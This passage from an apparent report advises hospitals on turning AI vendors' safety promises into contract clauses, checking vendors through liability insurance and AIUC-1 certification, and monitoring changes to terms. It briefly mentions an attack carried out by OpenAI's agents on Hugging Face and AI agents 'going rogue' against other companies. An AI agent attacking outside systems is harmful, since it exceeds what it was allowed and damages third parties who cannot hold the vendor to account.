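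A hospital is not a party to the agreement, so it could not normally sue OpenAI for breaking it or demand to see what the committee decided. It can ask OpenAI whether and when the committee reviewed the exact model the hospital is buying, and whether the committee set any conditions. OpenAI does not have to answer, but if it gives a false answer, the hospital will have a specific statement to show the attorney general.

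## Writing the promise into the contract and watching it

A hospital that wants to enforce a vendor's safety promises on its own has to get them written into its contract, because vendors' standard terms leave most of them out.

### What the standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide Claude "as is" and disclaim any warranty that its answers are accurate. The customer must judge whether an answer suits its purpose and warn its users to check facts independently. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement offered slightly more, warranting that the service would match its documentation, but a version dated 1 January 2026 has replaced it. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes parts of the new version that show some main provisions survived, but a buyer should work from the current text.

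| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | No warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Most the vendor will pay for a breach | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same, but with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Outsiders' claims the vendor will cover | Intellectual property claims, with no cap | The same |
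| Changes to the terms | Usually take effect 30 days after posting | 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers the change material, with most signed orders exempt |
| Leaving if security gets weaker | The customer may leave at any time | The customer may leave if it gives notice within five business days of the change |

Under these caps, a hospital that pays $1 million a year could usually recover at most $1 million, even if a patient had won $5 million from it because of the vendor's error. If the hospital pays monthly, it could recover only about $167,000 two months after signing.

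These terms do not look unusual. According to State of AI, an anonymous website, TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and that 17% of AI contracts warrant compliance with documentation. The site's figure for Anthropic's cap does not match the current terms, so its other numbers need checking too.

Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will "maintain or improve on" its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But under its commercial terms, the whole agreement consists of those terms and the documents they incorporate, and the policy is not one of the documents named. A customer would therefore struggle to claim that weakening those safeguards was a breach of contract. Under the same terms, neither side counts as the drafter, so the customer loses the usual advantage of having ambiguous wording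 read against the vendor.

OpenAI has said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Yet its *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf. This is understandable, since the customer decides which systems an agent can reach. The terms also tell hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and not to rely mainly on its output for decisions about a patient.

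Vendors put some promises in their contracts. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid it to train models on business customers' content. A customer could take a breach of that promise to arbitration, which the terms require for most disputes. But arbitration is usually private, so other customers might never hear that the vendor had lost.

### Clauses worth asking for

A buyer can negotiate clauses that make a breach easier to detect or more expensive, or that stop the vendor from escaping a promise by amending its terms. The last column of the table is a judgement based mainly on what vendors already concede in their standard terms, because they rarely publish negotiated contracts.

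| Clause | What it does | A large buyer's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The contract includes a dated copy of the safety framework | A new version no longer cancels the old promise | Poor if the buyer wants to freeze the policy, fair if the copy only serves as a baseline |
| The vendor gives notice before weakening a safeguard | The buyer can leave before the change | Fair |
| The vendor reports incidents within a fixed time | The vendor can't wait for a convenient moment | Good for incidents affecting the buyer, fair for others |
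| The buyer can read full audit reports | The buyer sees the scope and the failures | Good for security audits, poor for confidential safety reviews |
| The buyer can suspend or leave without penalty | The vendor loses the rest of the contract | Good |
| The vendor pays service credits or damages | A breach has a price | Good for small credits, poor for damages above the cap |

Even a large buyer can't realistically expect a developer to freeze its framework, because a developer with thousands of customers can't run different safeguards for each. But it can easily notify all of them of changes.

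The time limit for reporting an incident should start when any of the vendor's employees learns of it, not when its leaders do. That difference mattered in the Hugging Face case. A right to leave should cancel any minimum spending commitment. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the unpaid part of that commitment fell due immediately unless the customer was leaving for cause, such as a breach that OpenAI had failed to fix. Service credits are discounts on future bills, so they are little use to a hospital that wants to leave.

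In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its service would match the documentation it gives customers or makes public, but it is arguable whether a system card counts as documentation. A buyer could ask OpenAI to add one sentence to the order form saying that it does. The order form took priority over OpenAI's other documents in that version, so the warranty would then cover the system card's statements about safeguards.

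### What a small buyer can do

A small hospital can join others and negotiate through a purchasing group. Even ten hospitals together would account for very little of a frontier developer's sales, but they could make up a fifth of a specialist vendor's. They should therefore spend most of their effort negotiating with the specialist, which can in turn negotiate with the developer or build its product on another model.

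Customers can also look for better terms in public-sector agreements. In 2024 OpenAI had an enterprise agreement for buyers using the US General Services Administration's Schedule contracts, which are pre-negotiated deals for government purchasers. A private hospital may not be able to buy under such an agreement, but it can ask for any useful clause the vendor has accepted there. It should not expect too much, because OpenAI's standard 2025 agreement gave government customers no more rights than other customers, except where the law required it.

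For most small buyers, being ready to switch is probably more useful than a clause that is hard to negotiate. The hospital could sign for one year instead of five, keep its own set of test cases, and run them on a second product every few months. This would also protect it if the vendor stopped the service. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer if the law prohibits the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive, without owing anything for the resulting losses.

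### One promise as a contract clause

Anthropic's promise to "maintain or improve on" its safeguards doesn't specify who decides whether a change is an improvement. An invented clause could avoid that question:

> Schedule A lists the safeguards on the hospital's service on 1 January 2027 and includes a dated copy of the vendor's safety framework. The vendor will give the hospital 60 days' written notice before it changes or removes any of these safeguards. In an emergency, it may instead give notice within 24 hours after the change. The vendor will state in the notice what it tested and how the results changed. For 90 days after receiving the notice, the hospital may suspend the service or end this agreement. The hospital will owe nothing, including any minimum commitment, for any period of suspension or after it ends this agreement, and the vendor will refund prepaid fees for that time.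 If the vendor fails to give notice, it will pay the hospital three months' fees, and the cap on liability will not apply to this payment. This clause overrides the vendor's online terms, and only a document that both parties have signed can change it.

The vendor must report every change, so it cannot skip the notice by deciding that a weaker filter is an improvement. It might reasonably object that it adjusts some filters every week and that detailed notices would help attackers. The hospital could agree to list only the main safeguards and to keep the notices confidential.

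For a hospital paying $1 million a year, three months' fees come to $250,000, or about two minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The payment would help cover the hospital's costs but would hardly deter Anthropic. The hospital benefits mainly from the early warning and the free exit. If a specialist vendor signs the clause instead, it can pass on only what the developer tells it, so it needs a similar clause in its contract with the developer.

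The clause does little for anyone except the hospital. OpenAI's 2025 agreement states that it gives no rights to third parties, so a patient could not sue under it over a dangerous summary, and neither could a company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. They might have other legal claims, but better contract terms for the hospital would not compensate them.

### Insurance as a test of the vendor's claims

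Liability insurance can pay people outside the contract, and it also gives a buyer some evidence about the vendor. An insurer that covers a vendor's errors loses money if the vendor's safety claims are false, so it has a reason to check them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often simulate how likely a system is to make errors before they cover it, which amounts to an audit of the technology.

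However, an insurer can also cover a careless vendor and charge it more, so the buyer should ask about the premium as well as the limit. If a policy pays $10 million for one particular disaster, an insurer that charges $100,000 a year and expects to profit must believe that the yearly chance is below 1%. If it charges $1 million, it could believe the chance is almost 10%. The buyer should also ask which events the policy covers, because a policy that pays only for copyright claims is no evidence about the risk that the AI invents a drug allergy.

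Several companies sold cover for AI risks in 2026. Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. Armilla AI and AXA XL covered specific risks such as hallucinations, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are start-ups with ties to the Lloyd's of London market. A $50 million policy could matter greatly to a specialist vendor with $50 million in sales, but Anthropic takes in that much in under seven hours. Testudo's chief executive said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

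### AIUC-1

AIUC launched in 2025 to combine insurance with audits and certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, covering risks such as unauthorised actions. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained the certificate and insurance for its agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims against agents they had wrongly certified. That reply is a good one if AIUC bears much of the loss. If other insurers pay most of the claims,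 AIUC could earn fees from lenient certificates while those insurers carried the risk, so a buyer should ask who pays the claims.

AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, which would matter if it ever certified Anthropic's products. One of its founders used to work there, and Fortune (2025) listed the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors.

AIUC-1 is more relevant to an agent's behaviour than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC tests the agent itself. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and the vendor chooses which agent to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly retest.

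### When insurers exclude AI

Other insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for other policies, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would use these exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November they were spreading through both kinds of policy.

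A contract that only requires the vendor to carry errors and omissions insurance could therefore be worthless to the hospital. The hospital should ask for the policy's exclusions and check its own policies for similar ones. Policies that do not mention AI can also leave claims open to dispute, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

Cyber insurance is somewhat more reassuring. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) says that the victim of an attack by an AI agent may still be covered by an ordinary cyber policy, because cover usually depends on what happened rather than who did it. The company that operated the agent is less likely to be covered for the damage the agent caused.

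An exclusion doesn't show that an insurer thinks a particular vendor is unsafe. In *The coverage gap*, aicentral reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They are more afraid of a fault in one widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Even a careful vendor could lose its cover if it builds on that model.

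### A monitoring routine

Even a good clause can fail if nobody at the hospital is watching for changes. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer had five business days to say it was leaving after a change that weakened security, counted from the change itself. A hospital that checked every 30 days would have caught only about a quarter of such changes before the deadline. A weekly check would have caught most of them, though sometimes with no time left to decide.

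The hospital should save dated copies of the vendor's terms, usage policy, safety framework and system card when it signs, and again whenever they change. It can track the changes in a simple log. Nexcur (2026), a small firm that uses Claude, keeps one that lists the documents it reviewed, what has changed since the last review and how the changes affect its work. Monitoring services can also help, but ConductAtlas labels its summaries as model-written and unchecked, so the hospital should read the actual wording before acting.

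Most changes will not matter to the hospital. ConductAtlas recorded changes to OpenAI's service terms on 2 June, 13 June and 11 September 2026, and OpenAI updated them again on 13 November. The June 13 change added a section about a free learning hub. A short list of events can tell staff when to do a full review:

- The vendor weakens a safeguard, or changes a term on liability, notice or the hospital's right to leave.
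- The vendor replaces the model behind the product.
- The vendor, a regulator or a news organisation reports a serious incident.
- The vendor is late with a document it promised, such as a Risk Report that Anthropic should publish at least every six months.
- An audit report, certificate or insurance policy expires or changes its scope.
- Another company buys the vendor, since both developers' terms allow them to transfer the contract in a sale.

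One named person should then decide whether the hospital will keep using the product, restrict it, suspend it or end the contract, and should record the reason. This person should not be the manager whose project depends on the product, and should have a deputy to cover holidays. Clinicians should also practise writing their notes without the software, because the hospital cannot use its right to suspend it if it cannot manage a day without it.
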